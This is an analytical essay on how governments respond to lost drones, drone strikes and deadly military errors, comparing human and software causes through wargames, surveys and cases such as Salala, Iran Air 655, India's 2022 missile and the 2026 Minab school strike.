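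The expert group, about 48% of whom had served in the military, answered much as the American public did. Across the whole survey, people with military service were more willing than others to escalate after losing a drone, but no more willing after losing a crewed aircraft. CNAS suggests that they may regard an attack as hostile even if nobody dies.

Indian respondents were also somewhat more willing to escalate after losing a crewed aircraft than after losing a drone, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 130 people reading each version, the survey could easily have missed a difference of 10 points, so it doesn't show that Indians treat the two losses alike. They were much more willing than Americans to escalate over a drone, so the restraint Americans show over drones may not apply everywhere. CNAS suggests that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir may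 have made Indians used to cross-border fighting.

### Easier to send and easier to shoot down

People are more willing to put a drone in danger than a crewed aircraft. In the CNAS survey, almost 52% of the American public approved of sending drones into the disputed area when the rival had a 50% chance of shooting them down, and fewer approved of sending crewed aircraft. The Indian and expert groups also preferred to send drones. But the dissertation found that the public would rather send troops on a mission likely to succeed than a drone on one likely to fail.

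In the CNAS survey, 72% of the American public said they would shoot down a rival's drone over disputed territory, compared with 45% for a crewed aircraft. Schleusener's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons* summarises Lin-Greenberg's view that decision-makers often see downing a drone as a low-risk way to signal displeasure.

Lin-Greenberg tested this with a scenario in which an adversary's aircraft approaches a coalition base in the Middle East, closer than on earlier flights, and doesn't answer radio calls. Officers read that it was either a crewed Su-25 attack jet or a remotely piloted Shahed 129 drone, armed in both cases. When asked for the strongest response they thought appropriate, 51% would shoot down the drone and 10% would shoot down the jet. In a separate sample of 303 members of the public, the figures were 36% and 9%.

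Among officers who faced the drone, 59% mentioned hostile intent or the need to defend the base when explaining their response, compared with 36% of those who faced the jet. One officer suggested that the jet might be having radio problems, although a drone can lose its radio link too. The officers gave these explanations after choosing a response, so some may have been justifying a decision to fire. Still, the same behaviour seems to have looked more hostile when the aircraft had no crew. If that tendency extends to weapons that malfunction, a state may get less benefit of the doubt for a software fault than for an officer's mistake.

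Recent incidents fit the surveys. In 2017 Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone, though it had avoided firing on crewed Iranian aircraft that crossed the border. Iran made no public comment. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports that in 2025 NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat.

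### Pairs of real shootdowns

Turkey's shootdowns of a Russian drone and a Russian jet in 2015 come closest to a natural experiment, because they involved the same two states and happened about a month apart. Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone. After losing the jet and its pilot, it took the military and economic measures described earlier, bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, and moved to halt Russian tourism to Turkey. Its foreign minister also cancelled a visit.

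Even this pair differs in more than the pilot's death. Russia could deny that the drone was its own, but it couldn't deny that the jet was, because the pilot had been killed. The jet was also the second aircraft Turkey had shot down in a few weeks, so Moscow had more reason to see a deliberate policy.

Deniability has helped other governments stay calm. During the Cold War, the United States generally refused to acknowledge losing drones, even when rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals. The Soviet Union's capture of the American U-2 pilot Gary Powers in 1960 was much harder to ignore and led to the cancellation of a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg told Dizikes that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. The sailors' government would find it hard to conceal six deaths, whether an officer or software had caused them.

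A second pair of incidents is much less closely matched. In June 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone. President Trump said that nobody was in it and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of air strikes. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and the United States responded by mobilising a huge force.

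The two cases involved different opponents and presidents, and it isn't obvious that the United States responded more harshly in 1969. The mobilisation threatened North Korea with force, while American officials said the cyberattack damaged Iran's ability to target oil tankers. Deaths increase the pressure to retaliate, but a government that fears a wider war can still hold back.

Governments have also responded forcefully when the pilot survived. In a review of Lin-Greenberg's book on drones, Alnajar cites Israel's reaction to losing an F-16 in February 2018. The pilot lived, but Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences. A year later, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. India's national security adviser reportedly threatened missile strikes, but Pakistan released the pilot before India carried any out.

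The 2026 war between the United States and Iran has added incidents that are harder to interpret. On 9 June the United States struck Iran in response to the downing of an Army Apache helicopter the day before (RFE/RL, *Trump Says US Responds To Downing Of Helicopter With 'Very Powerful' Strikes*). An Iranian drone had reportedly brought the helicopter down (Day, 2026, *U.S. Attacks Iran*). In this case a machine attacked a crewed aircraft, but nothing suggests that the drone hit it by mistake.

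Later that month, the United States struck Iranian missile, drone and radar sites after a drone attack on a cargo ship. No injuries were reported from the drone attack, but Trump said it had violated the ceasefire, according to Binkley and Gambrell (2026) in *US strikes Iran in response to drone attack*. A broken agreement can evidently bring retaliation even when nobody is killed.

In September, Iranian forces brought down at least two American MQ-1 drones within days of each other, officials told CBS News (*Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days*, 2026). These losses are difficult to compare with that of the helicopter because the United States was by then blockading Iranian ports. During such a conflict, it is hard to attribute a strike, or the lack of one, to a single lost aircraft.

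### The argument of *The Remote Revolution*

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) combines the wargames and surveys with studies of American and Israeli drone operations, and argues that drones lead to "more but milder conflicts". Leaders use force more readily when they aren't risking a crew, and rivals are more willing to shoot at drones, but the side that loses a drone seldom retaliates hard. Drones also gather intelligence that can prevent a misjudgement.

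In the 2022 article, Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones, and to weaken sooner if it has few of them. He doesn't claim that drones prevent war. Alnajar objects that the evidence covers one incident at a time, whereas the book's policy advice concerns whole conflicts. Incidents could become frequent enough to cancel out the benefit of each one being milder.

Another of the book's arguments is closer to the patrol vessel's case. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Erik Lin-Greenberg, "The Remote Revolution"*, drone attacks are less likely to offend the target state's honour, and so less likely to provoke an aggressive response. If that is right, a machine can reduce retaliation when it is the attacker as well as when it is the target. But people control these drones and choose their targets. Lin-Greenberg told Dizikes that it is still an open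 question what happens as drones become more autonomous.

### Why restraint over a lost drone doesn't settle the question

In the wargames, drones reduced escalation when the drone was what got destroyed. That result doesn't show that a machine's error would also bring a milder response.

| Comparison | Who or what fires | Is the attack deliberate? | What the injured state loses |
|---|---|---|---|
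| Lin-Greenberg's wargames | A rival's missile forces, in both versions | Yes, in both | A drone, or an aircraft and four people |
| The patrol-vessel story | An officer or software | No, in both | Six sailors, in both |

A government could care little about losing its own machines and still be furious when someone else's machine kills its people. The drone studies are therefore compatible with the experiment in which experts were less forgiving of a rival's AI accident. Lin-Greenberg is an author of both. Participants in the wargames joked more out of relief that nobody had been aboard than because of the drone's technology, and the sailors' government would have no such relief.

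The officers were five times as likely to shoot down the adversary's drone as the jet, partly because destroying the drone would kill nobody. This suggests that people don't generally react less strongly to incidents involving a machine. If they did, the drone studies would count against the claim.

These studies give good evidence that endangering or killing people brings a stronger response than destroying equipment, at least among Americans. That effect may be much larger than any difference between responses to an officer's error and to a software error. All three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes, so a game that recorded only whether a team struck could not have shown a harsher response to a machine's error. A test of the patrol-vessel story would need to record how many targets each team attacked and how many deaths it was prepared to cause, or use an incident that angers people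 without making nearly everyone want to strike.

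## Drone strikes on another state's territory

By 2016 the United States had authorised about 574 drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, according to CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016). Because people choose the targets, these strikes can't show how a government would react to a mistake by software. They may still show whether people under attack resent the lack of a pilot on board, or only the deaths and the foreign missiles on their soil.

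### Datta Khel and Salala

Two attacks on Pakistan in 2011, one by drone and one by crewed aircraft, are the closest thing to a real comparison.

On 17 March 2011, one or more CIA drones fired about four missiles at a meeting in the Datta Khel area of North Waziristan, near the Afghan border. Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013) explains that local men had gathered to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. Taliban mediators were also there. Residents and news reports put the dead at up to 40, but an intelligence official disputed that figure, according to The Tech (2011). The dead included Daud Khan, the elder chairing the meeting. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Malik Daud Khan* relies mainly on a sworn statement that his son later gave to the High Court in London.

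In an unusual public condemnation, Pakistan's army chief, General Kayani, said the strike had "carelessly and callously targeted" peaceful citizens (Long War Journal, *Pakistan’s Army chief ‘condemns’ US Predator airstrike in Datta Khel*, 2011). Prime Minister Gilani said such attacks would strengthen extremists (The Express Tribune, *Gilani, Kayani condemn drone attack*, 2011), and the provincial governor called the strike an attack on the country's sovereignty (Pakistan Link, *Gilani, Kausar condemn drone attack in Datta Khel*, 2011). All these complaints could equally have been made about a strike by a crewed jet. The government also reportedly demanded an apology, but it kept open the roads through which NATO supplied its forces in Afghanistan.

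The second attack came on 26 November, at Salala. American ground troops near the border came under fire from hilltops just inside Pakistan. According to the Pentagon, their commanders didn't know two Pakistani army posts were there and mistook the soldiers for insurgents. They called in a gunship, two fighter jets and two attack helicopters, all with crews. Pakistani liaison officers told the Americans whom they were attacking, but 24 Pakistani soldiers died before the attack ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan-U.S. Relations*, which gives this account, describes fury among Pakistani officials and the public. Pakistan immediately closed the supply roads, evicted American personnel from the Shamsi airfield, boycotted a conference on Afghanistan in Bonn, and moved to renegotiate its agreements on supply lines and covert American activity.

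The roads stayed closed for seven months. Some American officials wanted to apologise, while others feared looking weak or admitting fault. Secretary of State Clinton was reportedly ready to apologise in February 2012, but dropped the plan after American troops accidentally burned Korans in Afghanistan. On 3 July Clinton told Pakistan's foreign minister, "We are sorry for the losses suffered by the Pakistani military", and Pakistan reopened the roads. Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan reopens NATO supply routes to Afghanistan* (2012) reported that the reopening depended on the apology. Other factors probably mattered too, since Pakistani negotiators had reportedly sought as much as $5,000 a truck, at least 20 times the earlier fee, and the closure had hurt NATO less than many commentators expected.

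### Why the harsher response to Salala proves little

Pakistan retaliated harder against the crewed attack, even though the drone strike may have killed more people. The two attacks also differed in nearly every other way, so this comparison is only weak evidence that drones provoke less retaliation.

| What differed | Datta Khel | Salala | Which attack it would make more provocative |
|---|---|---|---|
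| Number of dead | Up to 40 | 24 | Datta Khel |
| Who they were | Mostly civilians, by Pakistani accounts | Soldiers | Salala, at least for the army |
| Secrecy | Covert CIA programme | NATO operation, then a public Pentagon inquiry | Salala |
| Pakistani consent | Secret consent to drone strikes | No consent to attacks on army posts | Salala |
| Who fired first | The drones | The Pakistani posts, in Pakistan's view legitimately | Datta Khel |
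| Warning | None known | Pakistani officers raised the alarm during the attack | Salala |
| Recent quarrels | The release, a day earlier, of a CIA contractor who had shot two Pakistanis dead | The raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and a partial freeze on military aid | Probably Salala |

Consent is probably the most important of these factors. According to Carnegie Endowment (2016), Pakistani authorities secretly endorsed the drone strikes, although President Musharraf, who may have welcomed them in 2004, later withdrew that consent. A government with a secret arrangement can condemn a strike to satisfy its public and then do very little. Its statements are therefore a poor measure of how far it is willing to escalate, and closing a road that brings in foreign money and goodwill is a better one.

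Drones may have helped make Pakistan's consent possible. Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, note that Pakistan permitted neither American troops nor any other kind of American air strike. Perhaps its leaders found it easier to deny knowledge of an aircraft with no pilot aboard to capture. This would fit Lin-Greenberg's argument that drone attacks offend a state's honour less, but it concerns how a government feels about the intrusion, not whether it minds the deaths any less.

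Because of the anger over Salala, the Americans also lost Shamsi, the base from which their drones over north-western Pakistan reportedly took off. In May 2012 Pakistan's ambassador in Washington listed both an apology for Salala and an end to drone strikes among the conditions for better relations. Pakistan reopened the roads after getting the apology, although the strikes continued at a lower rate. The Pakistani government at the time seems to have valued an apology for its dead soldiers more than an end to the drone strikes.

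Salala is closer than Datta Khel to the officer's version of the patrol-vessel story, because people under fire misidentified their targets. The Pentagon's investigator found no intention to attack Pakistani forces and blamed poor coordination. Pakistan refused to take part in the inquiry, rejected its findings and published a timeline suggesting that the attack was "deliberate at some level". A year later the Pakistani commentator Haider (2012), in *Salala's ghost haunts Pakistan's current diplomatic push*, still called it deliberate, because American forces kept firing after the Pakistani army had warned them. Injured states evidently suspect cover stories even when no machine is involved. If they doubt claims of human error this readily, there is less room for them to be even more skeptical of claims of software failure.

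### Anger near the strikes and far from them

Research on how Pakistanis felt about drone strikes looks contradictory. The political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed 147 people from North Waziristan, where most of the strikes fell. Of these, 79% endorsed drones and 64% believed they hit militants accurately, according to Dawn's *Why drone blowback in Pakistan is a myth*. But Ahmed, Jenkins and Iftikhar (2017) found a desire for reprisal against Pakistan's government and army, as well as hostility to the United States and NATO. In a 2010 Pew Research Center survey, Pakistanis who knew of the strikes overwhelmingly thought they killed too many civilians, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Yes, Pakistanis Really Do Hate America's Killer Drones*.

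Daniel Silverman offers a way to reconcile these results in *Does U.S. drone warfare in countries like Pakistan really cause blowback* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). People who live under the strikes need to know who is being hit, because a wrong belief could get them killed. People elsewhere don't face this danger, so they can believe whatever suits their existing view of the United States, which most Pakistanis disliked. The tribal areas held only about 2% of Pakistan's population, so the country as a whole could be angry about the strikes while many residents of Waziristan approved of them. An official in the neighbouring province said that people got more upset the further they were from the attacks.

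Silverman's account is plausible but relies on small sets of interviews, from a place where both militants and the army gave people reason to be careful about what they said. Silverman also overstates what anger at drones achieved, crediting it with closing the supply roads and American drone bases. The Congressional Research Service attributes both the road closure and the American eviction from Shamsi to the Salala attack.

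If Silverman is right about distance, the patrol vessel's owner should worry more about the public in the capital than about the dead sailors' shipmates. The shipmates know how easily a radar track can mislead. Their government has to answer to the public, which will have no first-hand knowledge of the incident.

Two studies of violence after the strikes also found opposite effects. Mahmood and Jetter studied 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016. The Americans may have struck when they expected an attack, which would bias a simple comparison of days with and without strikes, so they used wind to isolate the effect of the strikes. Drones fly badly in strong gusts, so fewer strikes took place on windy days, and there is no obvious reason why wind would affect terrorism in any other way. Mahmood and Jetter estimated that strikes increased terrorist attacks over the following days and weeks, and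 they attribute 16% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan, and 2,964 deaths, to the strikes. Conventional regressions on the same data showed no effect.

They also found that strikes were followed by more anti-American protests, more internet searches for terms such as "jihad", and an angrier tone in a leading English-language newspaper. Articles that mentioned the United States but not drones became angrier too, so the newspaper's readers were getting a worse picture of the United States as well as of its drones.

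*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, by contrast, associates the American programme with 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the area it covered, which had about 21 a month in the year before. Both findings could be true, since drones may have weakened militants in the areas they watched while the strikes provoked attacks elsewhere in Pakistan. The studies also measure different effects, the first those of individual strikes in the weeks that follow, and the second those of the whole programme, including its surveillance. Critics argue that strikes in Yemen and Somalia also cause anger and help militants recruit. The results from Pakistan may not apply there, since they depend on local politics and on what else the Americans and the Pakistani government were doing.

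### The missing comparison with crewed aircraft

No known study has asked people in a country under attack to judge a drone strike and a crewed strike that killed similar numbers of people. The Pakistani studies compare drones with no drones, or with something that did much more damage. For example, many residents of the tribal areas preferred drones to the Pakistani army's ground and air offensives, but those offensives destroyed more homes and killed more civilians.

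Some indirect evidence suggests that the harm a strike does matters more than the type of aircraft. In 2013 President Obama required near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians. Lushenko (2022), in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, reports that civilian deaths in Pakistan then fell from about 13 a month to one or fewer. He also cites Neha Ansari's interviews with 116 Pakistanis who had lived with the strikes, which indicate that the change made the strikes seem more legitimate. The aircraft were still drones, so a switch to piloted aircraft can't explain the improvement.

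Crewed bombing has produced similar resentment. Mahmood and Jetter cite research by Dell and Querubin, who found that American air strikes in Vietnam increased support for the Vietcong. In Iraq, Silverman and colleagues found that people who had lived under the American-led air campaign against Islamic State, which was not confined to drones, were much less likely than others to hold false beliefs about it. Silverman describes a similar gap in Pakistan between people near the drone strikes and people far from them, so the gap doesn't seem peculiar to drones.

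People may resent drones themselves, but drones could also cause more anger by killing civilians more often. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes an analyst who found that, in one period in Afghanistan, drone engagements were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as engagements by crewed aircraft, though the average number of casualties in each such incident was similar. The analyst warned against generalising from that period. If it was typical, though, a country under drone attack would suffer more civilian deaths from the same number of strikes, and a survey that didn't hold deaths constant could mistake anger about those extra deaths for resentment of drones themselves.

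### What publics on the attacking side think

Far more surveys have asked Americans. In November 2015 CNAS gave 2,148 of them scenarios for an American air strike and asked whether they preferred crewed aircraft, drones, either or neither. When enemy air defences threatened the crew, 58% chose drones, compared with 23% when there was no such threat. When civilians were likely to be nearby, more people chose crewed aircraft (25%) than drones (16%). Telling people that the adversary was likely to retaliate did not significantly change their choice, so they don't seem to have thought of drones as a way to avoid escalation.

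Many respondents also knew little about the aircraft. More than half failed to identify the Predator as an armed drone, and 21% thought that the F-16, a crewed fighter, had no pilot. A foreign public may be no better informed. People can react to the difference between a drone and a jet only if someone tells them which was used, and they may hear it first from an angry politician.

Lushenko surveyed 555 Americans in March 2021 about a strike in which one fictional country's drone kills a terrorist and one civilian in another country. He varied whether the attacker used drones as a battlefield tactic or as a central part of its national strategy, and whether its allies had to approve the strikes. Respondents rated the strikes' legitimacy 6.2 out of 10 on average. Tactical strikes with allied approval scored nearly one point higher than strikes the attacker decided on alone, but allied approval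 did little to raise the scores of strategic strikes. Respondents also held the attacker almost half a point more responsible for the civilian's death when it acted alone.

This suggests that outsiders care who authorised a strike, but the approval came from the attacker's allies and not from the country it struck, so the survey didn't test whether that country's consent matters. In the strategic version, the attacker also had the most drones in the world and bases across the globe. Many respondents must have pictured the United States, and their answers may partly reflect their views of its actual drone campaigns. Every version involved a drone, so the survey can't show whether respondents would have rated a crewed strike differently.

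The political scientist James Igoe Walsh varied the weapon in an early experiment with 1,248 Americans, who read about planned strikes on terrorist camps in Yemen. Support was highest for a drone strike that was likely to succeed and would kill no civilians. It was lower for a raid that would cause about 25 American casualties, and lowest for a drone strike that would kill civilians. The raid differed from the drone strike in both weapon and casualties, so the experiment couldn't separate the appeal of the drone from the appeal of avoiding American casualties.

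Walsh and Schulzke developed this into a series of experiments in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), and reported that drones had important but nuanced effects on Americans' support for using force. McDonald and Walsh later cast doubt on part of that work in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020). They argued that leaders may choose drones where ground troops would be in most danger, so readers told of a drone strike may picture a more dangerous conflict. The stories therefore lack information equivalence, meaning that they differ in more than the weapon used. In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh told respondents that the choice between drones and troops had depended on the weather, and support for the attack no longer differed between the two.

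The experts who were less forgiving of a rival's AI accident had no such explanation for the choice of weapon. Having one might not have removed their harsher judgement, because McDonald and Walsh compared drones with ground troops and asked respondents whether they would support an attack, not how they would respond to one.

The same method could be used with Pakistani or Yemeni respondents, who have not yet been asked. They could read that a foreign air force had planned a strike with either drones or jets and that high winds had determined which it used. The missile would kill the same twelve people in both versions. If respondents were equally angry in both, the lack of a pilot would not be the reason for their anger.

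## Deadly errors between states, from Iran Air 655 to Minab

When one state kills another's people by mistake, the second state's response is in one respect better evidence than any survey answer, because the deaths are real and retaliation has consequences. But no two incidents differ only in the cause of the error, so the best anyone can do is ask the same questions about each one: who died, what went wrong, what the responsible state said, and what the other state believed and did next.

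| Incident | Deaths | What went wrong | What the responsible state said | How the injured side read it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | 269 people on a South Korean airliner, 62 of them American | The airliner strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet commanders took it for a spy plane | Denied it for days, then insisted the plane was spying | The United States called it a massacre | Sanctions on the Soviet airline and colder relations, but no military reprisal |
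| Patriot shootdowns, Iraq, 2003 | Two British airmen and, ten days later, one American pilot | Software on American air-defence batteries classed the jets as missiles | The United States acknowledged the errors and investigated | Britain treated its loss as an accident | New procedures, and Britain stayed in the coalition |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | 176 people leaving Tehran | An Iranian crew with a misaligned radar took the airliner for a cruise missile | Blamed a fault in the aircraft, then admitted human error after three days | Canadian investigators found recklessness but no proof of a plan; a senior Ukrainian official suspected intent | Demands for compensation and a case at the International Court of Justice |
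| Missile in Przewodów, Poland, November 2022 | Two Polish men | Almost certainly a Ukrainian air-defence missile that missed its Russian target | Ukraine at first insisted that the missile was Russian | Poland's president called it an accident, and NATO blamed Russia's barrage | A night of alarm, after which Polish aid to Ukraine continued |
| Russian drones over Poland, September 2025 | None | About 20 drones crossed the border; the cause is disputed | Russia denied aiming at Poland, and Belarus said jamming had led drones astray | Poland called it deliberate | NATO jets shot some down, and the alliance sent more forces to its eastern border |

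Poland was the injured state in the last two incidents, which makes them especially useful to compare. It responded more forcefully to the drones, which killed nobody, than to the missile that killed two of its citizens. The main reason was probably that the missile came from a country Poland was helping to defend, while the drones came from that country's attacker. Twenty drones also look less accidental than one missile, and Poland had by then lived beside the war for three more years.

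### Malfunction as an official explanation

Governments often blame the equipment first. Iran said a technical fault had brought down Flight 752. Belarus blamed jamming for the drones over Poland. India blamed a malfunction for a missile it fired into Pakistan, and five months later it blamed three of its officers.

If such an explanation turns out to be false, the injured side has a second grievance. When Iran admitted that it had shot down Flight 752, Iranians protested against its earlier lie, and foreign governments had good reason to wonder what else it was hiding.

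The 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado jet is the clearest software error in the table. British investigators found that the Patriot system's criteria for recognising a certain kind of missile were so broad that a returning jet could match them. They also found that the jet's identification equipment had probably failed and that the Patriot crew had little time to question what their screens showed. Britain had access to the evidence and no reason to suspect that its ally wanted to kill its airmen. A malfunction is easy to believe under those conditions, which are absent between rivals.

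Governments that spend heavily on military AI have a reason to blame human error instead of a machine, because a software failure could endanger the whole programme and not just one officer's career. The injured side may then suspect that officials are blaming people to protect the programme.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Flight 655 had taken off for Dubai about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time.

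The ship carried Aegis, an automated combat system that follows aircraft by radar and helps the crew choose targets. Aegis can fire without a person's approval in some modes, but that morning the captain, Will Rogers, gave the order. The system's recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily past 12,000 feet and sending a civilian identification code. But the crew told Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and had sent a code linked to Iran's F-14 fighters.

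The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had set the identification equipment to query the spot over the airfield where the plane first appeared, and didn't update the setting as the plane flew on. The altitude was harder to follow than it should have been because the big screens didn't display it. Operators had to read a number on a small display and work out whether it was going up or down.

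Aegis's track numbers may also have added to the confusion. The system first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship was using for the same plane. The number 4474 later went to an American jet that was descending far away. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who asked what 4474 was doing could then have received accurate information about that jet instead of the airliner.

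The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Fogarty thought that stress had led the crew to interpret what they saw as the attack they expected. By that account, people made the fatal mistake, though the design of the displays made it easier to make.

Iran never accepted that there had been a mistake, partly on the grounds that the ship was too sophisticated to make one. Iranian officials pointed out that one of the most advanced warships in the world had tracked the airliner correctly and received its civilian code, that the plane was inside a recognised air corridor, and that the crews of other American ships nearby had not thought it hostile. They asked how such a ship could mistake an Airbus for a fighter. This is the same reasoning as in the earlier worked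 example of a near-perfect machine, applied here to a human crew, because Iran assumed that people with such good equipment would know what they were shooting at.

Iran had many other reasons for doubt. The United States was leaning towards Iraq in the Iran–Iraq War, and American forces had sunk or crippled several Iranian vessels that April. The Pentagon first said, wrongly, that the airliner was outside its corridor and descending. American officials also maintained for years that the *Vincennes* had been in international waters, when it had entered Iran's. Sailors on other American ships had nicknamed the *Vincennes* "Robo Cruiser" because its captain handled it aggressively. President Reagan expressed deep regret but called the shooting a proper defensive action, and the Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his period in command.

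Iran went to the UN Security Council, and two weeks after the shootdown it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. A theory of escalation might predict a violent reply if Iran believed that the Americans had killed 290 people on purpose. Iran was losing ground in the war by then and had several reasons to stop, but some historians think its leaders took the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to join the war in earnest. Investigators also suspected for a time that Iran had ordered the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 that December in revenge, though prosecutors eventually blamed Libya. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

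So the belief that a killing was deliberate can frighten a weaker state into backing down. An experiment that measured only how hostile the act seemed, or how much retaliation it deserved, would have led to a badly wrong prediction of Iran's behaviour.

### India's missile

On 9 March 2022 a supersonic cruise missile flew from northern India into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu, a town in Punjab province. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, so the incident is evidence about how a rival interprets an error rather than how it responds to deaths.

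Pakistan's military announced the incursion the next day. India waited until 11 March, when its defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the accident deeply regrettable. In August the Indian air force said instead that an inquiry had found that three officers departed from standard procedures. The government dismissed them.

Pakistan was therefore told first that a machine was at fault and later that people were, which is rare for a single event. In March its foreign ministry demanded a joint inquiry. It asked what safeguards India had against accidental launches, why India hadn't warned Pakistan at once, and whether the armed forces had really been handling the missile. India's later decision to blame three officers made no visible difference to Pakistan's response. In August the ministry dismissed the Indian findings as inadequate and again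 demanded a joint inquiry.

Pakistan regarded the three people dismissed as scapegoats, which is some evidence against the idea that injured states calm down once there is a culprit to punish. The evidence is weak because five months had passed, Pakistan had a new prime minister, and there were no grieving families for a punishment to satisfy.

Pakistan held back before either explanation was given. Bloomberg reported that it had prepared to fire a similar missile in return, but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. A lone missile without a warhead, with no troop movements behind it, made little sense as an attack. The timing also helped, because the same radar track would have been much harder to read as an accident in February 2019, when the two air forces were fighting over Kashmir.

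India reportedly shut down its missile systems to prevent another launch but didn't use the hotline between the two countries' senior commanders. The shutdown was the right precaution for a fault that might recur, but it could have done little to reassure Pakistan unless India told Pakistan about it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children.

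Many people suspected AI before there was any evidence about its role. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) traces the suspicion to reports that the US military had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in capturing Venezuela's leader, and to a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to ask how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran.

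The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame for the strike, but officials thought that unlikely and described a common human error. According to the preliminary findings, officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, set the missiles' coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school's building as a military target. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite pictures show a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Albergotti's sources argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images and a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

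Later reports described a larger role for software. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the Maven system had recommended the school, among other sites, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. Nothing in these accounts suggests that software ordered or carried out the strike.

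People had chances to catch the error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform had repeatedly shown staff alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter, cites Bloomberg's finding that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database. The headline names only AI as the cause, but the article also lists outdated intelligence and deep cuts to the staff who protect civilians, alongside overreliance on AI.

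Minab therefore belongs with cases involving AI decision-support systems, between human error and machine error. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* suggests that if a tool like Maven merely repeated the old label, it didn't create the mistake but may have given it "a false aura of analytical confidence".

Iran had made up its mind much earlier. In the first days of March it asked the United States what threat Iranian schoolchildren had posed (Global News (2026)), and in July its state broadcaster, Press TV, still called the strike a massacre in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). Others place the fault elsewhere on the scale. American officials call the strike a mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is closer to carelessness.

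In September, a UN fact-finding mission judged the strike reckless. It concluded that the missiles had hit their intended building and were not strays from the attack on the base, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. An officer can aim at a building on purpose and be wrong about what it contains, so this was not a finding that the United States had deliberately attacked a school, although some headlines reported it as one. The mission faulted the Americans for not checking properly, a failure it called "beyond mere negligence", as Anzalone (2026) notes in *UN Report*. These judgements range from mistake to massacre, and none of them depends much on whether an analyst or a program passed on the old label.

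The American government did little to make its account believable. President Trump first blamed Iran, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site. The head of Central Command later conceded only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes, and the White House rejected the UN findings. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no answer. Central Command had the inquiry's findings in April, CNN reported in an article carried by KEYT, but as of 23 October the Pentagon had not published them or said when it would.

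A prompt admission might not have persuaded Iran either. The New York Times compares Minab with the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Three Chinese citizens died. President Clinton apologised in public and the United States paid compensation, yet Chinese officials rejected the explanation, crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, and Beijing suspended military contacts. AI played no part in that bombing. Blaming an old database sounds unconvincing to the victims' compatriots, whether or not a computer recommended the target.

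It is nearly impossible to say what retaliation Minab itself caused. Le Poidevin (2026) reported that by 4 March the UN mission was condemning both the attack on Iran and Iran's retaliatory strikes across the region. Those strikes followed an assault on the whole country, and Iran would surely have launched many of them even if the school had not been hit. The deaths may have hardened Iranian opinion or made a settlement more difficult, but we cannot observe what would have happened without them.

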